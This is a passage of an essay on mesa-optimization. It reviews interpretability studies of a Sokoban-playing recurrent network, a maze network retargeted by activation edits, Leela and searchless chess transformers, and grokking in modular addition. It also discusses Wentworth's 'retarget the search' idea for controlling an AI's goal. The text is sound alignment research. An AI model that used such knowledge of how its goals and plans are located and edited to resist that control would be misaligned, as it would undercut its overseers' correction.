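The network uses a design called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps from one step to the next. "Conv" stands for convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every square of the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation per square. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, so it computes nine layers per move. It also carries its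 activations over to the next move.

The training was model-free, meaning the network had no simulator of the game and no built-in planning algorithm. It received a picture of the board and a reward: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every move. The network is recurrent, the type for which Vendrov had thought Wentworth's argument about recursion was strongest.

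### Signs of planning in behaviour

Guez and colleagues deliberately measured planning by behaviour, without asking how the network worked. They reasoned that it would be odd for a definition of planning to exclude a network that imitated a planning algorithm almost perfectly. They looked at whether the network handled new situations well, learned efficiently from its training data, and performed better when given extra time.

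DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN with a similar built-in tree search, solved 57%. When tested with seven boxes after training on four, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance, while a smaller version with one layer and one pass per move lost 18.5%.

The larger network also generalized better from little data. When both networks trained on only 10,000 levels, the gap in performance between training levels and unseen levels was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for the smaller version. If having fewer weights made a network general, the smaller network should have had the smaller gap. But DRC(3,3) also does about three times as much computation, which may matter more than its extra weights.

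To test whether extra computing time helps, the experimenters made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same picture. This raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. In the levels that the network solved only with extra time, it had otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

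A gain from extra time suggests that the network plans, but doesn't establish it. Each kernel covers only a few squares, so a network using simple rules of thumb might also need several passes to combine information from opposite sides of the board.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside another DRC(3,3) network. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, if either happened at all. Both directions depend on what the network does later in the level.

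Each probe had 160 weights and received only the 32 activations at the square in question. It did far better than a probe trained on the picture of the board, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the answer. Adding the activations at neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at the corresponding place in its own grid.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the activations to make the network take the long one. Adding them in the last layer worked 99% of the time for the player's route and 81% for a box's route. Random directions of similar size worked 28% and 4% of the time, respectively. The decoded plans also improved when the player had to stand still for five steps. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time around when the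 probes could decode its plans reliably.

Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They could send a box in a chosen direction in 49% of cases by editing the activations. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box.

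In most cases, when they stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it formed and followed a better one. Flint's definition requires this kind of recovery, which the regression networks lacked. The network recovers only while the level is still solvable, so a single push can take it out of its basin of attraction.

### Walking in circles

The network sometimes walks the player in a loop without touching a box, which loses 0.1 points per move and leaves the board unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that these loops serve to give the network more time for computation. Most loops begin within the first five moves, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them.

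Interventions support the idea that the network loops to gain time to compute. Making it stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early loops. When the experimenters replaced a loop with an equally long pause, the network made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained networks with a smaller penalty for doing nothing. These networks paused more often, but the total time spent on loops and pauses stayed about the same.

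Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to favour stored heuristics over search. In this Sokoban setup, the penalty is small compared with the reward. A four-move loop reduces the score by 0.4 points and finishing a level adds 10, so the loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about 4 percentage points.

### How a plan grows

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the 2024 network and found that they didn't need probes, because many individual channels, which they call path channels, already stand for a direction. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box-right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

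Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is square 7, to the right. The box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6, so the finished plan consists of high activations at those six squares in a box-right channel.

The plan starts at both ends. Kernels that take the picture as input activate square 1, where the box is, and square 6, next to the target. Other kernels then extend the plan, one by copying activation a square to the right, in the direction of the push, and another by copying it a square to the left. After one application, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active, and after two, the whole row is active. Extending the plan from the box alone would have taken five applications.

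When a path turns, turning kernels copy its activation to another channel, such as from box-right to box-down. These kernels are weaker than the ones that continue a path straight ahead, so the path tends to turn only when it can't continue in the same direction.

In the corridor, if the plan extended one more step to the right, the next copy would land on square 7, which would mean pushing the box off its target. Channels that mark the target prevent this by subtracting enough from the activation on that square to cancel it. Walls have a similar effect, so the plan doesn't normally run through them.

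Walls can also produce negative activations, and the same kernels carry these back along the path. In one 20 × 20 level, the chain that began at the target reached a fork and went straight on, because the straight kernel is stronger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another. Negative activation then spread back from the second wall and weakened the path until the other branch at the fork, which led to the box, replaced it. When the experimenters made the activations at the wall positive, the network kept the bad plan and tried to continue it through the wall.

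They repeated this test in 512 levels, on plans that had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the negative square positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 49% of cases in the channels for the next few moves. They suggest that negative values in the channels for the next few moves are also used for other things, such as choosing between paths.

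The network chooses between paths at squares where two directions compete. If a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down, both paths are active at first. The channels for imminent moves inhibit each other, so a slight advantage for "down" at the box's square grows until "right" disappears. When the experimenters removed the connections between the channels for these two directions, both paths stayed active.

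The network also has to plan a route for the player, who pushes the boxes. To push a box down, the player must stand above it, so a player channel copies the box-down plan one square higher. Player channels also extend a path from the player to the box. Another set of channels picks out the direction at the player's current square, and the final layers turn it into a move. When the next picture arrives, the player's new position cancels the finished part of the plan.

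Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel, while the earlier push inhibits it in the short-term channel. Once the earlier push is over, the inhibition ends and the later push moves into the short-term channel.

### Ablations, edits and other networks

Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. They tested this by erasing what a group of channels had retained from the previous step and letting the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the long-term plan therefore seems to be in the path channels,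 though the others also contribute.

They also tried to change the next move in 10,000 positions by editing channels according to their labels. The table compares the results with those of the best probes from 2024.

| What the experimenters edited | How often the chosen move followed |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
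| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the player probe | 20.7% |

The player channels score poorly partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included both situations. The very high scores in the first two rows are weak evidence of planning, since those channels come after the network has chosen a move. The 86.3% score for the box channels is better evidence. It slightly exceeds the probe's score, perhaps because the probe also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

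Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. Most also developed the mutual inhibition pattern. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. That method is imperfect, but the similarity makes it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run. In the original network, the inhibition pattern was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, or less than 1%.

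All five networks have the same design and play the same game, so a different design might learn something else. Bush and colleagues do report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a DRC network that plays a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### What convolution supplied

The extension rule is compact in that it has few effective parameters, but much of this compactness comes from convolution. A 3 × 3 kernel between two channels has 9 weights, whereas separate weights for every pair of squares on a 10 × 10 board would number 10,000. The designers chose an architecture that applies the same rule everywhere on the board, so the rule's uniformity is not evidence that training prefers short rules. Small kernels also move information only about one square at a time, which makes a spreading path a natural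 solution.

Guez and colleagues tried an LSTM without convolution. It solved only 74% of levels, and a network of that type gained nothing from extra time. Varied levels didn't seem to produce the same ability without a design that already treated all squares alike.

The network still had to learn everything specific to Sokoban: channels that represent directions, kernels that extend paths from both ends, negative values at obstacles, and competition between paths. Convolution does not guarantee any of these, since a convolutional network could also have learned a large collection of rules about local patterns of boxes and walls.

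The trained network is less compact than it could be. It has 20 box-movement channels for four directions, divided unevenly, with 3 for up and 6 for down. Convolution shares weights between squares but not between directions, and the network learned each direction separately instead of learning one rule and rotating it. Some of the duplication is useful, because copies in different layers let a plan spread several squares per move, and other copies store pushes for later. Another 21 channels have no clear interpretation.

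Most of the network's weights, about 0.8 million of 1.29 million, are in the block that turns the final layer's activations into a move. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this block with a read-out of 135 parameters, which chose the same move as the original block 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels.

The replacement also let the network run on larger boards, because the original block accepts only one size. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions. On levels made of one long zigzag, it succeeded up to 15 × 15 and failed at 16 × 16 and above, however much extra time it had.

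The 2025 analysis explains why. Activations fade as a path gets longer, and the paths in training were never very long. Suppose an activation keeps 80% of its strength each time the path extends by one square. Then 11% is left after 10 squares, and about 0.1% is left after 30. If we multiply the kernels by 1.2, each extension keeps 96%, and 29% is left after 30 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 would make each extension stronger than the last, and errors would grow too. The real network has gates that complicate this arithmetic, but it behaved in much the same way.

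Scaling up the network's kernels let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the fork, which it had previously failed. Taufeeque and colleagues give the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4 in their main text but 1.2 in their appendix. The appendix also reports that a factor of 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop, so 1.2 is probably correct. Either way, the network had learned a procedure that works on boards of many sizes, but at a strength suited to the boards it trained on. The learned gradient step was similarly limited, because its step size suited only inputs in the training range.

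### Whole plans and an explicit objective

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and choosing the highest-valued one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They found no evidence that it had several plans at once, they couldn't train a probe to read a plan's value, and extra time didn't help the network more on levels where A* had to do more work. In 2025, they disagreed with that conclusion and described the same network as a mesa-optimizer that pursues a goal by internal planning.

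Their later case rests on four parts they expect any search algorithm to have. The path channels represent states. The extension kernels act as a partial model of the game, because they shift activation to where a push would take the box, and obstacles block impossible moves. The preference for going straight helps determine which paths to extend. Activation strength serves as a value, since it spreads back from targets and obstacles and determines which path survives.

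The last part is the most doubtful. The penalty for each move favours short solutions, and the network usually takes the shorter path. But Taufeeque and colleagues set the network's activations to represent two partly drawn paths, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter path two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The network seems to favour whichever path connects sooner or more strongly, and this is normally the shorter one only because paths grow at a steady rate.

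This doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, visits every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on. The first route it finds to the exit is the shortest, though it never compares the lengths of two routes. It does, however, explicitly test whether it has reached the exit.

In the Sokoban network, the nearest equivalent to scoring a candidate plan is when a chain that starts at a box meets one that starts at a target. The objective is spread across the channels that mark targets, the kernels that start chains there, and the inhibition that suppresses the weaker path. Researchers can find these parts and alter what they do, so the network represents its objective under a loose reading of the internal-search definition. If the definition requires a separate part that scores candidates, the network has not been shown to meet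 it, because nobody has found one.

It is also unclear whether the network compares whole candidate plans. The competition that Taufeeque and colleagues describe happens at single squares, between directions for one box. A whole plan assigns every box to a target, which can be done in 24 ways with four boxes and four targets, and the route for one box may block another. Bush and colleagues show the network switching a box's planned target, which looks like evaluation but could also result from many local competitions. The 2025 account doesn't explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

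The evidence that the network searches over pieces of paths is much stronger than the evidence that it searches over complete solutions. Searching over pieces is enough to make the network a plausible mesa-optimizer, and a far better candidate than the one-layer regression network. Its search falls short of the "babble and prune" that Wentworth's critics had in mind and is closer to what he expected, because the network builds a plan from both ends and discards bad branches early.

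### A maze network with a movable destination

Someone can redirect a system that has little of this machinery. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a different network, which moves a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Unlike the Sokoban network, it keeps no activations from one move to the next.

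During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. As with the red doors, two goals fitted the training equally well: reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and occasionally to neither. In mazes where the two routes diverged, always predicting that the mouse would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time.

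One of those distances was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after controlling for path length. It shouldn't affect a program that simply looks for the shortest path to the cheese. The behavior looks more like that of a rule that responds to nearby cheese, though a search using a rough heuristic could also produce it.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels with 32,768 activations in total. The activations in 11 of these channels visibly follow the cheese. The experimenters replaced the activations in those 11 channels with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

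They then set a single activation in one channel to a large positive value at a chosen location. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for locations near the route to the top-right corner and often failed elsewhere. On 13 × 13 mazes, they measured the average probability that the network gave to each move along the direct path to the chosen square. This was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

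The team didn't need to find a search procedure to do this. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, their original forum post, says that they could often redirect the mouse but didn't yet know how or why it worked. The edit would succeed whether the network runs a search in the layers after the edit or combines a general pull towards the cheese with local rules about walls.

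### Can we retarget the search?

Wentworth has proposed using this kind of editing to make AI systems safe, an idea he calls "retarget the search". If training tends to produce general-purpose search, the search may take its goal as an input stored somewhere identifiable. Researchers could then find that goal and replace it with their own, so it would no longer matter which goal training had produced. This requires the goal to be separable from the rest of the system, and the heuristics to remain useful after the goal changes.

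The Sokoban network partly meets these conditions. Its extension kernels work for any arrangement of targets, so most of the machinery depends more on the environment than on the destination, as Wentworth predicted. But the destinations come from the picture, and anyone can change them by drawing the targets somewhere else. There is no obvious place to specify a different sort of goal, such as using as few pushes as possible. Even the network's tendency to take short paths is a side effect of how quickly the kernels spread activation.

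The edits to the Sokoban network also changed its plans without changing its goal. After the experimenters stopped editing, the network usually went back to working towards the original targets, as we should expect from a system that plans. Control over a plan can therefore look like control over a goal for as long as the editing continues.

The maze network could be retargeted although nobody had demonstrated that it searches, so successful retargeting is weak evidence for search. This partly helps Wentworth's proposal, which might work even on systems that don't search. But the maze network's goal was spread across at least 11 channels for the cheese and other unidentified circuits, and the network had a separate tendency to go to the top right. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up on mazes with several things to collect, found that the network chose among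 them using regions of strongly negative activation rather than specialised channels. These regions became much more positive as the network collected the items.

The maze edit also may not change a goal. The edited channel could record where the cheese is, so that editing it gave the network false information about the cheese's location without changing its tendency to move toward cheese. Another experiment in the forum post fits this reading. The team measured the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference while the mouse moved. The mouse often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. The same subtraction worked in other mazes only if their cheese was in roughly the same place.

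The distinction hardly matters for sending a mouse to a particular square, but it would matter a great deal for a goal that isn't a location. An edit that moves the apparent cheese can't make the mouse avoid cheese or visit every dead end, because the rest of the network still steers the mouse toward the apparent cheese.

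## Chess networks that play without a search program

The Sokoban network could walk in circles to gain time to plan. A chess network that picks its move in one pass through its layers can't gain time this way, and it can't repeat a step of computation as often as needed. Chess is still a good place to look for learned search, because people have written excellent search programs for it and the same network can play with or without one.

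### Work done during play and work done in advance

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network outputs a policy, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It visits a move more often if the policy gives it a high probability or if it leads to positions with good values, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

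*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that these visits also supply the policy's training data. If a search makes 300 visits to one move, 80 to a second and 20 to a third, the targets for the policy are 75%, 20% and 5%. After training, the policy produces roughly these percentages without building a tree. Later searches start from better guesses and produce better targets.

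Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. Direct optimization computes an answer for the situation at hand, as a tree search does. Amortised optimization uses many solved examples to learn a mapping from situations to answers, then applies it to new situations. Collecting the examples takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best move, while an amortised one would find only the best guess that its training data supports. Leela combines the two, since its search relies on learned guesses.

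The training targets contain each move's share of the search visits but not the search tree, so we can't tell from the training whether the network examines continuations or recognises patterns. Millidge's question about mesa-optimizers is whether amortised training will produce a direct optimizer inside the network. He was unsure, but thought that a fixed number of steps and a lack of recurrence would make a powerful one difficult to build. One reader replied that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization needs.

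### Twenty-four years of engine time

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far amortised optimization can go in chess. They took 10 million games, containing about 530 million positions, from the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move. It made 15.3 billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each, which would take one copy of the engine about 24 years.

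"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes transformers with up to 270 million weights, trained to predict the Stockfish engine's estimates of the chance of winning, sorted into 128 equal ranges. To choose a move, a short program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The program does not examine the opponent's replies.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from positions in the training data. The network is far too small to hold a plain list of the estimates, which would take about 107 billion bits at 7 bits each. Its 270 million weights take 4.3 billion bits at 16 bits each.

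Against other programs, the network's rating on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low rating, including that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. In their own tournament, the network was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. By the standard rating formula, it would score 8 or 9 points in 100 games against that version.

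The table gives tournament ratings and puzzle scores for several systems. AlphaZero is an earlier engine that, like Leela, learned by playing against itself.

| System | Tree search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
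| Leela, value only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 search steps | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million weights, about a tenth as many as the large transformer, but it plays better than the transformer when combined with tree search. Since the search program is short, this fits the argument that search is a compact way to specify good play. It also fits Vendrov's reply that search takes more computation, because AlphaZero needs hundreds of evaluations per move, while the transformer needs about 30, one for each legal move. Ruoss and colleagues warn that such comparisons are rough, because the systems differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive.

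Some of the transformer's failures occur because it keeps no plan from one move to the next. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million weights could force checkmate in three moves or in five. Both options fell in the top range of predicted chances of winning, and it chose the slower one. At the next turn it might switch to another winning plan, and it sometimes lets a won game become a draw. To reduce this, the experimenters let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so the Lichess ratings include a little help from search. The network also receives only the current position, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw.

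Among smaller networks with the same number of weights, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell slightly to 79.5% with 32. More layers could allow more steps of an internal search, but they could equally allow more elaborate pattern recognition.

### Future moves inside Leela

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which of these it does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version of Leela's network with the tree search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. They looked for evidence that the network looks ahead, meaning that it represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

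The team started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker network could solve, because a player can find many good moves without looking ahead. They also discarded the ones that Leela got wrong, since they had no reason to expect the network to represent the right continuation. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. Many of these begin with a sacrifice. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

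In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. At layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which is enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square, excluding the first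 move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million attention scores, and setting only this head's score between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. In longer puzzles where a rook made the third move, for instance, the experimenters stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of that move's destination. Blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. A probe could also predict the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with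 random weights.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" concludes only that the network it studied looks ahead in some complicated positions. Its experiments followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which the paper would call search. The puzzles were also heavily selected, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

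### Rival lines and forgotten solutions

Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found weaker but detectable signals. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good continuations, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move of one continuation often made the first move of the other more likely, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines.

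Other results suggest something closer to a collection of special cases. The layer-12 head matters most in puzzles that end in checkmate, while a different head is more active in the rest. The effects also depend on which moves share a destination square. But the layer-12 head responds to similar patterns whether they occur early or late in a line, which suggests that some mechanisms are reusable. Cruz says the experiments can't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

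In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computations of a newer Leela network into simpler features. For each position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, only about 7% of the features in the two lists combined appeared in both. They describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves. But an image classifier could also use mostly separate features for cats and trucks, so separate features don't show that the network compares plans.

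In one position, the network gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing one of White's own pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, raised the checkmate's probability to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. A tree search that checks every legal move would find the checkmate immediately.

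Sandmann and colleagues found that such failures are common. They worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Patching, the layer-12 head and the probes gave similar results on both sets. In the forgotten puzzles, the network seems to represent the winning continuation and make some use of it, but something else outweighs it.

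A preference for safe play probably explains why the network fails the forgotten puzzles, which its earlier layers had solved. The correct moves are mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, but the network played a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. When the experimenters edited the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But in a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4% of those for which no layer had found the answer, so the edit may do more than uncover hidden solutions. It may simply make the network play more aggressively, which is often right in puzzles.

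The network seems to fail on the forgotten puzzles because a habit that helps in ordinary games leads it to the wrong move in these unusual positions. The training target doesn't explain the failures. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average. The last layer isn't generally harmful either, because the full network is about 600 rating points stronger than the same network stopped one layer earlier.

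### The one-second grandmaster

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that we should expect this kind of mixture. A chess grandmaster with one second to move has no time to search a tree and relies on heuristics instead. Years of slower analysis shaped those heuristics, and they may well produce the move that a long search would have found. The choice approximates the result of optimization, but the grandmaster isn't optimizing during that second.

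The essay argues that networks without recurrence probably work similarly because, as Vendrov also argued, a fixed number of layers allows little search. Strong play is poor evidence against this view. The essay says that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, plays better than the best humans even without its tree search, but that either simulated moves or good heuristics could explain this.

The view predicts that a general-purpose model will use different circuits for chess and Go, although one tree-search program could play both. It also predicts that a network trained to pack items into a knapsack will not learn the standard method, which repeats one simple step. One reader disagreed with the second prediction and expected a network with enough layers to learn that method.

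Search is a matter of degree, although the grandmaster example makes it look all-or-nothing. Even a grandmaster with plenty of time skips most of the tree, and skips more of it as their judgement improves. Someone with five seconds might check one forcing line, and someone with ten might check two. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* accepts this and concludes that current transformers already do a little mesa-optimization in a messy form. A reader of Millidge's essay similarly placed direct and amortised optimization on a spectrum, and compared this spectrum to Demski's distinction between selection and control.

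If any degree of search counts, however, saying that a network searches tells us very little. It would be more useful to know whether the network can work out a consequence that no stored pattern suggests, and how many moves ahead.

### Positions where stored patterns mislead

Experimenters could test whether a network searches or relies on stored patterns by using pairs of positions that look almost the same, where a familiar move wins in one and loses in the other because of a detail that matters several moves later. They could vary how far ahead the detail matters and, separately, how unusual the position is. Errors should increase mainly with the number of moves the network has to look ahead if it searches, whereas if it relies on stored patterns, they should increase mainly with how unusual the position is, even when the detail matters only two moves later.

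The forgotten puzzles are the closest existing test, and they show that the chosen moves aren't enough to tell whether the network looks ahead. Its moves suggested that it didn't, but its activations contained much of the solution. Experimenters would therefore also need to repeat the patching of two rival lines in strange positions. If the network compares lines, making the end of one look worse should make it more likely to choose the other, even in those positions.

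The results might still be mixed, because a search that relies on learned heuristics would also get worse in strange positions. Cruz suggests trying chess with slightly different rules, but the results would be harder to interpret because a network could search competently using the old rules it learned and still lose.

### The network alone and the whole engine

Leela's full engine clearly meets the internal-search definition, since it examines possible moves and scores them by their predicted results. But people wrote that search, so the engine isn't a mesa-optimizer. People also wrote the program that picks the best of the transformer's 30 or so predictions, which is a search only one move deep. There is good evidence that Leela's network alone looks ahead along one line of play, and some evidence that it considers two. But nobody has identified a part that scores whole lines, and the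 network can rank a safe move above a checkmate in one. The case for calling it a mesa-optimizer is therefore weaker than for the Sokoban network.

Both the network and the engine meet the outcome definition when their opponents are weak enough, because they then reliably win from many positions. Adding 400 steps of search to Leela's policy raises its rating by 566 points, so it can reliably win from more positions and against stronger opponents. One weakness of the transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates is that its moves can keep a winning position winning without bringing checkmate any closer.

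Under the goal-description definition, "it is trying to win" predicts the engine's moves very well and those of Leela's network fairly well. On the forgotten puzzles, "it prefers safe moves" describes the network better. Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine plays the correct moves when the network has enough search, so "it is trying to win" is then the better description again. For the transformer, "it keeps its predicted chance of winning in the top range" explains the indecisive play in won games better than "it is trying to give checkmate", which doesn't explain it.

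## A network that learns modular addition

Chess has far too many positions for a network to store the best move in each one, but even a small network has room for every answer in modular addition. In experiments, such networks have memorised their training examples and then, much later, replaced the memorised answers with a general rule. Both solutions fit the training examples, so we can ask why training should lead to the compact rule instead of memorisation.

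### A table and a rule

To add modulo 113, we add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 40 is 90, but 100 + 50 is 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits to record, so a full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. The program "(a + b) % 113" produces the same answers and is 13 characters long, or 104 bits.

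Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The dimensions they give imply about 227,000 weights, which at 16 bits each could hold more than 40 copies of the table. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. The network has to learn the order from the sums.

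### Generalising long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, were the first to report what happens in such experiments. They trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation, usually modulo 97, and tested them on the remaining entries. In one run on division, a network trained on half of the table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of it right. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

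The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For an operation that combines rearrangements of five objects, when the training set was around 25% to 30% of the table, reducing that share by one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, performance on seen and unseen entries improved more or less together.

### Addition as rotation

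Nanda and colleagues worked out what their network does after it generalises. On a clock face, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because adding hours means adding angles and a full turn returns to the start. The network does something similar with 113 positions on a circle. If consecutive numbers are k positions apart, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113.

The network's input weights turn a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. Its middle layers combine them using two standard identities:

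cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then give every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single circle, a small inaccuracy could put a wrong answer ahead of the right one. If k is 1, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

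This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network perform much worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced its loss by 70%. The output weights use only ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of middle-layer activations, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Removing those ten directions made the network perform worse than random guessing.

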